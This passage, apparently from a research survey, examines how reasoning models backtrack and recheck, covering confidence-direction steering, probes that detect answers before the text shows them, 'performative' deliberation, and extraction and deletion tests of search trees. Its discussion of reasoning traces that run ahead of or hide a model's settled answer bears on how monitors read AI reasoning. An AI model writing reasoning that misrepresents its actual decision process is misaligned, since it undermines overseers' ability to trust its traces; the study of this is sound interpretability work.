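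Training on texts that include rechecking seems, unexpectedly, to improve a model's first answer more than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces that stopped after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, always with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longest traces, which contained many more rechecks, gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

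These studies measure changes of answer, so they miss any backtracking that happens before the model proposes its first one. Suppose a model solving 4-queens tries Q1=1, finds that both branches below it fail, moves to Q1=2 and then states the solution. It has backtracked twice but proposed only one answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model may backtrack before it proposes an answer, but they study only what follows a proposal. On the hardest benchmarks in Kang and colleagues' study, the first answer came later in the trace, which leaves more of the text uncounted. A change of answer can also result from something other than backtracking, such as a corrected multiplication.

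d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked inside the working for changes of strategy. They collected more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning, on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles. A language model judged whether each trace dropped one approach for a different one. It found such a shift in about 6.3% of traces, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest.

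This figure isn't a count of backtracking either. Moving from Q1=1 to Q1=2 keeps the same strategy, so the most ordinary return to a choice point wouldn't count as a shift. The procedure also counted only shifts marked by a verbal cue, so it missed any that the model made without one. The models were also weak. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles even after training.

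A hard problem can cause both a shift and a wrong answer, so lower accuracy after a shift doesn't mean that shifts do harm. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the R1-distilled Qwen model, the average probability that a new paragraph would begin with "Wait" was 25.8% in traces with wrong answers and 15.4% in traces with right ones. But when Hwang and colleagues stopped the model from writing "Wait" and four other words typical of its wrong traces, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. The model writes these words more often when its reasoning is going wrong, but on balance they appear to help.

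### Confidence and the decision to stop

Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model stops rechecking once it is confident enough in its answer. To look for this confidence in the activations, they added a sentence after each proposal: "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". The probabilities of the ten digits then gave an average rating. They divided the proposals into high and low confidence at the median rating and took up to 100 from each group. If h(p) is the model's activation vector at the end of the added sentence after proposal p, the confidence direction is

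v = (1/|M⁺|) Σ h(p) − (1/|M⁻|) Σ h(q),

where p runs over the high-confidence proposals M⁺ and q over the low-confidence proposals M⁻. This is simply the average of one group minus the average of the other. If activations had only two components, the high group might be (4, 1) and (6, 1), and the low group (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (5, 1) and (1, 2), so v = (4, −1). It points mainly along the first component, where the groups differ most.

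Researchers can then steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of v from its activations while it writes. Cheng and colleagues tested this on single proposals. Subtracting v raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word by 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the model, and adding v lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34.

They also steered continuously from a proposal in the middle of the trace to the end. Adding confidence shortened the remaining text by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four proposals, while subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so the extra text can't have corrected many errors.

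Steering from the first token did more harm. It shortened traces by 8% to 20% but lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points on average. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2026, Olmo 3 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, though with four attempts per problem, this is a difference of only six attempts. When Cheng and colleagues waited 5,000 tokens before steering, most of the average loss disappeared. They think that early confidence suppresses backtracking at steps where the model needs it. If so, the useful backtracking happens in the part of the trace that answer counts don't cover.

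In one of their examples of doubt, Olmo 3 searched for the smallest set with a certain property and proposed the correct answer, 107. It then wrote "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller" and carried on, though it had not identified a fault in its argument or a guess to undo. With added confidence, the model continued from the same point by writing that it had consistently arrived at 107, and then stopped.

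Steering activations along this direction changes how often the model continues, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to continue. In unsteered traces, the link between stated confidence and stopping was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.15, though the highest possible value for these data was only about 0.59. Models also sometimes stopped without confidence, for example after mentioning how long they had already spent.

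An increase in "Wait" also doesn't have to involve a drop in confidence. Cheng and colleagues computed a second direction by subtracting the average activation at mid-trace proposals from the average at final ones. It steered the backtracking words about as well as the confidence direction did, but barely affected the model's stated confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.028.

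### A direction from before the reasoning training

An earlier experiment traced part of the mechanism to a model that had never learned to reason at length. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version of it fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They generated 300 traces with the fine-tuned model and used a language model to mark where the traces backtracked. They ran these texts through both models and recorded the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average of these recorded activations to get a direction.

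The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When Ward and colleagues steered the fine-tuned model with the base model's direction, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as with its own direction. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. Control directions, such as one computed from sentences with deductions, had much less effect in the fine-tuned model. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the score of "wait" as an output word, so it appears to represent something more abstract, which later parts of the fine-tuned model turn into the word.

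The base model thus already represented some feature that comes before backtracking, and fine-tuning connected this feature to a new behaviour. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models usually acquire the word by training on texts that contain it. Adding the direction was enough to make one fine-tuned model produce more of these words. But the direction was present in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and absent in some where it did, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals. Nobody knows what the direction represents, though uncertainty is an obvious candidate.

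They measured success by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so the steered model may have rechecked more without undoing more guesses. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined what follows "wait" in the same fine-tuned model. They identified a small set of internal features that raise or lower the probability of the word. Altering different features produced different continuations, including starting again from the beginning, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. Of these, only starting again resembles a solver's move, the restart, which abandons every guess at once.

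### Answers that activations contain before the text does

If a model has already settled on its answer when it writes "Wait", the word can hardly report a search for that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early the final answer becomes available in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions were multiple-choice, with four options. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the answer that the model would eventually give:

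- A probe predicted it from the activations of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, a second language model, read the partial trace and named the answer it indicated, if there was one.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The table gives the difference between these rates.

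| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1 on hard questions, information about the answer increased at nearly the same rate in the text and the activations, but a clear difference remained for GPT-OSS. The measure compares rates, so a constant lead throughout a trace would also score zero.

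Boppana and colleagues use the term "performative" for text in which a model continues to deliberate without disclosing that it is already confident. The term need not imply intent to deceive. Training rewards the final answer, with little or no penalty for writing at length after an early decision. On the easy questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance.

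They then looked for turning points in DeepSeek-R1's traces on the easy questions. The monitor labelled each one as a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a backtrack. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. These traces had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others, so turning points were about half as common when the model was confident throughout. This is a weaker result than the claim in the paper's summary that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. The other group also includes traces in which confidence merely dipped below 90%.

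Most of the turning points were reconsiderations. The monitor detected 0.001 backtracks per step in the confident traces and 0.003 in the others, so roughly one in 15 to 20 turning points was a backtrack. Questions that mostly require recall offer few choice points, so backtracks would probably make up a higher share in a constraint puzzle.

Within a trace, turning points didn't consistently come before or after large changes in the probability of the model's leading answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where this probability changed by at least 20 percentage points, and for turning points within ten steps of them. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change as elsewhere. This didn't hold on hard questions, and in GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the change. The results also varied a lot with the length of the window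 and the size of the change required. Readers therefore can't assume from a "Wait" that the model's answer has just changed or is about to.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces both read like deliberation, but the probe's answer changed in only one. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident before the trace began, and its confidence stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about a print statement in Python 3, the model first favoured an answer based on Python 2, with about 90% confidence. It identified the difference between the versions at step 38, and the text and the probe both changed to another answer at about that point.

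In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar step-by-step comparison on seven benchmarks, using nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They treated a model as committed when its activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps. The most common type of mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, was a step during which the probability barely moved. Li and colleagues interpret these steps mainly as continued writing after the model had settled on its answer. Replacing the text of steps with only this type of mismatch changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

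The agreement on GPQA-Diamond was between 70% and 81% for every model, which fits the results for DeepSeek-R1 on the same questions. It was lowest, at 4% to 37%, on ProsQA, which tests planning on graphs and is the benchmark closest to a search. The R1-distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which Cheng and colleagues also studied, solved 98.3% of the ProsQA problems.

That result needs some caution because, with a threshold of 0.3, a model counts as committed even if it is evenly divided between two answers. Li and colleagues also track only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one appears undecided. In a large sample, 68.4% of the mismatched steps fit more than one category. The most common category suggests that much of the text comes after the decision, but the exact figure of 58% doesn't mean very much.

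### Telling one "Wait" from another

These findings fit together if the same word can introduce three different situations:

| What "Wait" reports | In the text | In the activations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a change | the model withdraws a guess or answer and adopts another | the leading answer may change, before or after the word | the Python question |
| doubt | the model questions a step or answer that may survive | confidence is low enough for the model to continue | the answer 107 |
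| neither | the model goes over a settled answer again | confidence in one answer stays high | "New World Order" |

All three can occur in a single trace, and the position of a "wait" partly indicates which one it is. Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at successive points and measured the probability that the model would go on to give the correct answer. In traces that reached this answer, the probability usually jumped at some point. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". Rethinks often introduce another approach, while many recalls announce a double-check.

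But a model that writes "wait" early doesn't necessarily change course. "Wait, that's interesting" may come before the jump and build on the current idea. Hwang and colleagues also compared the R1-distilled Qwen model with s1.1-32B, which was trained from the same base model on only about 1,000 traces. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many early "waits", but each was only about a quarter as likely to be followed by a large rise in the probability of the correct answer, so it had learned less well when to use the word.

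*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines a trace from a small Qwen model with at least a dozen "Waits". After the first, at token 54, the model starts a check. After the second, at token 103, it corrects its reading of the problem. After the twelfth, at token 1,273, it questions a step it has already confirmed and generates 700 more tokens without progress. The first two are useful, but neither takes the model back to a choice point.

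A reader can identify a written backtrack from the text alone if it includes both the abandoned guess and the alternative tried next. Doubt is harder to tell from empty repetition, because "let me double-check" can introduce either. A probe can help if it shows whether the model was still undecided.

However, a probe for the final answer can't confirm that a written backtrack happened inside the model. The DeepSeek-R1 probe distinguishes A, B, C and D, but doesn't track whether Q1=1 is in force, whether Q2=4 is still open, or whether the model restored any earlier state when it wrote that it was going back. Probes for individual guesses and candidates, like those Kniazev and Fijalkow built for their Sudoku model, would come closer to showing this.

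## Recovering the search tree from a trace and testing whether it matters

Psychologists were recovering search trees from transcripts long before reasoning models existed. From the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then used the transcripts to work out what each person knew at each moment. They drew the result as a problem behavior graph, in which each node is a state of knowledge (everything the person has inferred or assumed so far) and each branch is an operation that adds to it.

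Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, give a short example. The puzzle is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The instructions told the subject to say whatever came to mind, and the experimenter said "please talk" after any silence. Counting columns from the right, the opening minutes reduce to three operations:

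| Lines of the transcript | What the subject says, in short | Operation | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | each D is 5, so T is zero | process column 1 | T = 0, carry 1 into column 2 |
| 20–22 | two L's and the carried 1 make R, so R is odd | process column 2 | R is odd |
| 23–25 | two L's make an even number, and the 1 makes it odd | go back and process column 2 again | R is odd |

The graph has one return, from the third state to the second. Waterman and Newell draw this return because the subject processes column 2 twice and their convention gives each visit its own node. In a solver's terms, though, it is only a recheck. The graph also omits lines where the subject writes down results or looks for a letter to work on, so its shape depends on what the analyst counts as an operation.

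### What people leave out

A transcript can also omit steps the person took. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) estimate that players consider at most about a hundred positions in up to fifteen minutes of analysis. Players may not mention every position, so the true number could be higher, though Newell and Simon thought it could be no more than double. Players also go over the same move several times, looking further ahead each time, which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot called progressive deepening. A return to an earlier move therefore doesn't necessarily mean the player has given up on another.

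In the 1980s, K. Anders Ericsson and Simon gave a general account of such reports. People can report what they are currently attending to, but not the steps of an automatic process, such as recognising a familiar position, because only its result reaches their attention. On this account, thinking aloud may slow people down but usually doesn't change the order of their thoughts, whereas asking them to explain themselves can. A transcript is therefore more reliable for showing that a step occurred than for ruling one out.

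The same caution applies to a model's trace, but researchers can also delete a passage from the trace and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a person.

### Three ways to draw the tree

Current methods use a language model as the analyst, in the role of Deransart's reconstruction function.

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the tree and the path through it separately. Each node in the tree is a partial solution, and its parent is the partial solution it builds on. The path lists the nodes in the order the trace visits them and labels each move as a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. Verifications and backtracks both return to an earlier node, but the labels distinguish rechecking from backtracking, which the graph of the DONALD puzzle does not.

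They tested the extraction in two ways. The first used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The researchers built 82 trees with known properties, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a reasoning trace for each, and corrected the traces by hand. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recover the trees and compared them with the originals:

tree similarity = 1 − (nodes to insert or delete) / (nodes in the larger tree).

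The average was 0.943. A separate score for the moves averaged 0.940, but it compares only how often one type of move follows another, so a correctly labeled backtrack that goes to the wrong place wouldn't lower it. The test was also fairly easy, since the traces came from known trees and the same model wrote and read them.

For the second test, people inspected trees extracted from real traces on a set of maths problems. They judged 81% of the first extractions correct for DeepSeek-R1 and 80% for QwQ-32B. With three extractions per trace, at least one was correct for 90% of DeepSeek-R1 traces and 94% of QwQ-32B traces, but someone still has to identify the correct one.

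*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more mechanical rule. A language model first condenses the trace into a numbered list of the steps that led to the answer, leaving out backtracking and rechecks. A program then cuts the full trace at "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and similar markers. The language model matches each fragment to one or more steps on the list, and each match becomes a node. If a node's step comes later in the list than the previous node's, the node continues that branch. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node whose step is one earlier than the new node's and starts a new branch there.

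Suppose a model working on 4-queens has just refuted Q1=1, Q2=4 and writes, "Wait, let me check the diagonals again." In Zeng and colleagues' format, this is a verification of an existing node. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, it becomes a new branch because it belongs to the same step as the fragment before it. The branch's label should mark it as a validation, but anyone who counts branches would count the recheck as an alternative.

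Jiang and colleagues judged their trees by how well the trees predicted whether an answer was correct. For DeepSeek-R1, a small neural network given the trees was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a prediction from response length alone. The network also received a running token count at every node, so some of its success may come from using length more flexibly. A tree can also predict correctness without matching the one a careful reader would draw.

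A third approach combines many traces for the same question into one graph. It cuts the traces into sentences or shorter pieces and merges those with the same meaning. Each node is then a statement that may occur in hundreds of traces, and each trace is a walk through the graph. Researchers have checked such graphs without a human-drawn graph for comparison, by reading samples of the merged statements and by using the graphs to predict, from the start of a new trace, how often the model will answer correctly.

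Such a graph can show which approaches a model tends to take, but it is a poor record of any single search. A statement like "Column 3 has no free row" may be true under several guesses, and merging its occurrences into one node loses track of which guesses were in force each time. A return to a node shows only that the model repeated a statement, which could be part of a backtrack, a recheck or a summary.

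### Search trees in a board game

We could extract a search tree perfectly and still not know whether the model used it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with a board game called four-in-a-row, which they chose partly because models have probably seen far less of it than of chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins.

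They ran a tournament with 27 models, counting different effort settings of the same model separately. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Complete traces were available for only 14 of the models, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the 1,092 games in which at least one of those 14 played.

GPT-5 read each trace and arranged the moves the model had considered in a tree. A node at depth 1 is a move the model might make now, a node at depth 2 is a reply by the opponent, and so on. When the model returned to a move, GPT-5 merged the new material into the existing node. The tree therefore doesn't record the model's path, including any returns to earlier moves, so it can't show whether the model backtracked or rechecked.

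To check the extraction, a human annotator drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. The extracted trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to the hand-drawn ones, and 75% matched exactly. Most of the others differed by about one node. The extractor found 97% of the annotator's nodes at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4. Searching for coordinates alone would not have worked, because models also name squares when they describe the board. A program that searched this way found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while the annotator had marked 6.3 as moves.

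The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models, compared with an earlier estimate of four to six for people. That estimate came from fitting a model to people's moves, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. Models whose trees included more first moves won more often, but once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, deeper trees made no measurable difference.

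### Three rules for choosing a move

They then asked which parts of a tree best predict the move a model makes. All their prediction rules start from the same kind of score for a board position, which adds points for central pieces and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts the opponent's points for the same features. The rules differ in how they use the scores deeper in the tree.

Suppose a trace covers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. The position after A scores 3 and the position after B scores 2, from the point of view of the model making the move. The replies to A lead to scores of −2 and 1, and the replies to B lead to scores of 1 and 4.

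| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| myopic | 3 | 2 | A |
| full tree | min(−2, 1) = −2 | min(1, 4) = 1 | B |
| discounted, γ = 0.2 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.0 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 | A |
| discounted, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | B |

The myopic rule scores only the position right after each move. The full-tree rule assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model. In deeper trees, it takes the maximum where the model moves and the minimum where the opponent does. The discounted rule mixes the two, with γ as the weight on deeper positions. Here, the better move changes from A to B when γ passes 0.25.

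A formula turns these values into probabilities:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, and the full-tree rule gives it 5%. If the model plays A, this turn supports the myopic rule. For each model and rule, Chen and colleagues adjusted the weights in the score to make the model's actual moves as probable as possible, then compared the results.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule in 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule in 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. A fourth rule, which ignored the trace and scored every legal move, did worse than the rules that used the tree, so the candidate moves listed in a trace carry information about the choice.

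Chen and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a more general scoring formula. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, but γ was no longer negligible for three of them, at 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so we can't conclude that deeper positions have no influence for these models.

They suggest several reasons why the myopic rule does so well. Transformers may be bad at passing values up a tree that is spread over a long text. Models may use a different method, such as looking for obvious threats. Ignoring distant positions could also be sensible if the model often gets them wrong.

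The way the rules treat a partly explored tree may be a further reason. Suppose the model considers one reply to A, which leads to a score of 1, and no replies to B. The full-tree rule then lowers the value of A from 3 to 1, leaves B at 2, and predicts B. But the model may have looked at that reply only to check that A was safe, and then played A because it was. The full-tree rule would then predict the wrong move even though the model used its lookahead. The myopic score also takes some account of the opponent's next move, since it counts the opponent's lines of three, each of which threatens an immediate win.

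To check that their method could tell the rules apart, Chen and colleagues simulated players that followed either the myopic or the full-tree rule. The fitting procedure identified the right rule in both cases for 12 of the 13 models. This makes a statistical accident unlikely, but the models may still have used a strategy that wasn't among the candidates.

### Deleting branches

A good prediction doesn't show that the text caused the move, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role, the first move it belonged to, and the depth of every move simulated in it. Chen and colleagues then deleted selected paragraphs, gave the model the edited trace as its finished reasoning, and had it choose a move again.

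They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing these alone changed at most 2.1% of moves. They then removed either the whole branch for the chosen move or the largest branch for a move the model had not chosen, and afterward put some of the paragraphs back. The table gives the percentage of moves that changed for each of the three models.

| Edit, in addition to removing the final decision | Chosen branch | Largest unchosen branch |
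|---|---|---|
| whole branch removed | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| paragraphs with only depth-1 moves restored | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| paragraphs with only depth-2 moves restored as well | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The first row is strong evidence that these models use their text. Deleting a large unchosen branch had almost no effect, so a gap in the trace can't by itself explain the damage from deleting the chosen one. Decoding an answer early from a model's activations is weaker evidence, because it shows when the answer is available but not whether the text contributes to it.

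Chen and colleagues conclude from the other two rows that the shallow evaluation of a move drives the choice and that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect. That conclusion depends on what the restored paragraphs contain. One label marks paragraphs that close a branch with a verdict, such as a statement that a move looks strong. Such a paragraph may name only the candidate move, so it would count as depth 1 even if the verdict came from five paragraphs of replies and counter-replies.

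Restoring the verdict without the analysis is like keeping a derived line in a proof and deleting the lines that support it. The experiment therefore shows that the models could usually make the same choice without the deeper paragraphs once they had the shallow ones, but it doesn't rule out that the deeper paragraphs influenced what the shallow ones said. Researchers could test for that influence by deleting the deeper analysis before the model writes its verdict, then letting it continue.

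### Why a rejected branch can still matter

A similar objection applies to the tiny effect of deleting an unchosen branch. In the 4-queens search, the solver moves on to Q1=2 because Q1=1 failed. Once the trace contains the solution 2, 4, 1, 3, deleting the failed branch won't change the answer, because the solution is already there to copy. But if that branch had been missing when the solver chose its next guess, the rest of the trace might have been different.

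A rejected move in four-in-a-row could work the same way. A model may find that its first move loses, look for a better one, and find the move it eventually plays. By the time the researchers delete the first move, it has already prompted the search that led to the final one. Removing the entire branch also removes the rejected move from the list of candidates, so the model is unlikely to go back to it.

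A more revealing edit would keep the rejected move in the trace and delete only its refutation. The second row of the table comes close to this. When only the shallow paragraphs of the unchosen branch were restored, 2.1%, 0.0% and 1.7% of moves changed. For two of the models, this is slightly more than when the whole branch was left out. The differences are small, and the restored paragraphs could again include the verdict that the move was bad.

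Sampling new continuations from different points in a trace avoids part of this problem. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there. They estimate it from 128 continuations. If c is the trace so far, x the question, y the model's eventual answer and y\* the correct one, then

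potential(c) = P(y = y\* | x, c).

Suppose half of the continuations that start just before the model explores Q1=1 succeed, and 90% of those that start just after it has refuted that guess do. Exploring the failed branch then helped, even though deleting it from the finished trace would change nothing. The potential can also fall, and Bachmann and colleagues found sharp drops in 18% of the correct traces by Qwen3-32B on a set of competition maths problems, and in 41% of those by a much smaller Qwen3 model. These drops often occurred when the model followed an approach that looked promising but led to a dead end or a wrong answer.

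A constant potential is harder to interpret. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a necessary long multiplication may leave the potential unchanged because the model can reliably do it. The same is true of a refutation that the model would write again in nearly every continuation. Resampling measures how much it helps to have a passage already written, not whether the model could succeed if it never wrote the passage.

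### Rebuilding what was deleted

In most deletion tests, a model that is free to keep reasoning may also write the missing branch again and reach the same answer, which would make an important passage look useless. Chen and colleagues largely prevented this by marking the reasoning as finished and allowing at most 64 new tokens, enough for a move but not for a new analysis.

The models still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of cases after the whole branch for it was removed. They could have re-evaluated the board internally, since the position remained in the prompt, or used the paragraphs describing the board and its threats, which stayed in the trace. In those cases, the branch may have described an evaluation the models could make without it, or they may have needed it to find the move the first time but not afterwards.

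Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single game is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In four-in-a-row, a player can often find a reasonable move by looking quickly at the threats on the board, so it can ignore most of its lookahead and still do fairly well. This works less well in constraint problems. On the 4-queens board, Q1=1 and Q1=2 both leave options in every column after forward checking, and the search has to go deeper to find that one of them fails. A model that actually solves such a puzzle in its text has to use those deeper nodes, so the same deletion test could give very different results.

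### Readable trees and used trees

A search tree is readable if a person or program can recover its branches from the text, and it is used if changing those branches would change what the model does next. Extraction tests whether the tree is readable, while deletion or resampling tests whether it is used. A result on one test doesn't establish the result on the other.

Zeng and colleagues, for example, used the shape of the tree to help select good answers. They generated three traces for each Game of 24 problem and kept the one whose successive attempts were furthest apart in the tree. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 82% with this method, compared with 76% for a majority vote. The shape of the tree helped identify correct answers, but a model that tries a wide range of combinations could produce such a tree whether or not its earlier failures affect its later attempts.

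The four-in-a-row traces contain a readable tree, but only the branch for the chosen move clearly affects the decision. For the deeper nodes and the rejected moves, the evidence is weaker than the small percentages suggest. A model could also use a tree that isn't readable, if it tracked its branches in abbreviations that an extractor misread.

### When only a summary is available

Both kinds of test need the original trace. Chen and colleagues had to leave out 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developers provided only summaries of the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excluded GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for the same reason.

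A tree extracted from a summary of a reasoning trace shows how the summary is structured, which may not be how the model searched. If the tree has three branches, the model may have explored thirty, and the summarizing program may have merged or dropped the rest. The program may also have described a recheck as a new attempt. Even an exact match with a human annotator's tree wouldn't rule out these errors, because the annotator would be reading the same summary.

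Deletion fails on a summary because the summary wasn't in the model's context while it was working, so removing a sentence from the summary can't remove anything from that context. An outside researcher also has no original trace to edit and feed back to the model. Only someone with access to the full trace can find out which alternatives the model wrote down and whether they affected its choice.

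## Formats that keep the branches

Even with the full trace, researchers have to extract the search tree afterwards, usually with a second language model that makes mistakes. Some systems instead mark or separate the branches while the model is working. Their designers mostly want to save time or memory, so a clearer record is a side effect, and its clarity depends on what the system keeps.

The 4-queens search is a convenient test because it contains a failed guess, Q1=1, with two failures below it, and then the solution 2, 4, 1, 3 under Q1=2.

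### A program that holds the tree

In Tree of Thoughts (2023), an ordinary program stores the search tree and calls the model for small jobs. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) describes a version that uses beam search. One call proposes next steps, another scores them, and the program keeps the best few at each depth.

For 4-queens, the program might prompt the model for possible rows for the first queen, keep the two boards with the highest scores, and then prompt it for a second queen on each. Each call includes only one branch, but the program can log every branch, with each board's parent and score. A reader can rebuild the search tree from this log without interpreting any prose. In Deransart's terms, the log is a faithful trace of the program's search, even though nobody can see how the model arrived at a score.

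The log also shows that this search, unlike a solver's, can drop branches it has not refuted. If the model gives its highest scores to Q1=1 and Q1=4, the program drops Q1=2 and Q1=3 because of their lower scores and never returns to them, even though they are the only openings that lead to a solution.

Tree search of this kind is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler prompting, partly because it branches even at trivial steps. With four proposals per board and two boards kept, four columns take 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 calls for proposals alone. Chain-in-Tree first decides whether a step needs alternatives. One version simply asks a model. The other samples several next steps, groups the equivalent ones, and computes

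r = (size of the largest group) / (number of samples).

If r is at least 0.5, the program continues with a single step. After Q1=2, every sample should propose Q2=4, so r = 1. At the root, two of five samples might propose Q1=2 and the other three might each propose a different row, so r = 0.4 and the program branches.

On two sets of maths problems, asking a model directly cut tokens, calls and running time by 75% to 85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. The sampling version saved up to 80% in most settings but was unstable in a few. Both versions make the log less informative, because when a board has only one successor, a reader can't tell whether the rules forced that step or the model treated it as routine.

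*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) delays branching even longer. The model writes one complete path, and the system then picks points on it and samples alternatives from there. This used 7% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling separate traces from the beginning, with similar accuracy. The record shows where each alternative leaves the first path, but a fork doesn't mean that the first path failed there.

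### Threads that fork and rejoin

Other systems let the model decide when to branch. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes a scheme in which the model issues a command that starts several child threads. These threads cannot read one another's text. When they finish, their results go back to the parent thread, which continues writing.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to play Countdown in this way in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*. In 4-queens, the parent could give Q1=1 to one child and Q1=2 to another. The first child would write out its two dead ends and return no solution, and the second would return 2, 4, 1, 3. The parent's text alone doesn't show whether the first child refuted Q1=1 or just gave up, but a reader with all the saved threads can check.

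With a limit of 4,096 tokens per thread, the model solved 83.4% of problems, compared with 60.0% for a model that wrote its search as one text. Reinforcement learning had raised the first model's accuracy from 75.5%, and its average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. The model had learned to search more, but there was little sign that it searched better. When the researchers made it use ten child threads, its accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after.

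*Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) keeps the failed branches in the main text. It fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples to mark the goal, each path and the conclusion with tags. The model has no access to the other paths while writing one, but it has access to all of them when writing the conclusion. Both dead ends under Q1=1 would therefore remain available to the model and the reader. The path for Q1=2 would come second on the page, but the failure of Q1=1 would not be why the model tried it. The system scored about as well as ordinary models of its size on competition maths and ran up to twice as fast.

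*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each branch as a subtask or a trial. A subtask is a part that the final answer needs, such as one of two distances in a geometry problem. A trial is one of several competing attempts, such as Q1=1 or Q1=2 when the aim is to find one solution. Proving that a puzzle has no solution requires every trial to fail, so each trial becomes as necessary as a subtask.

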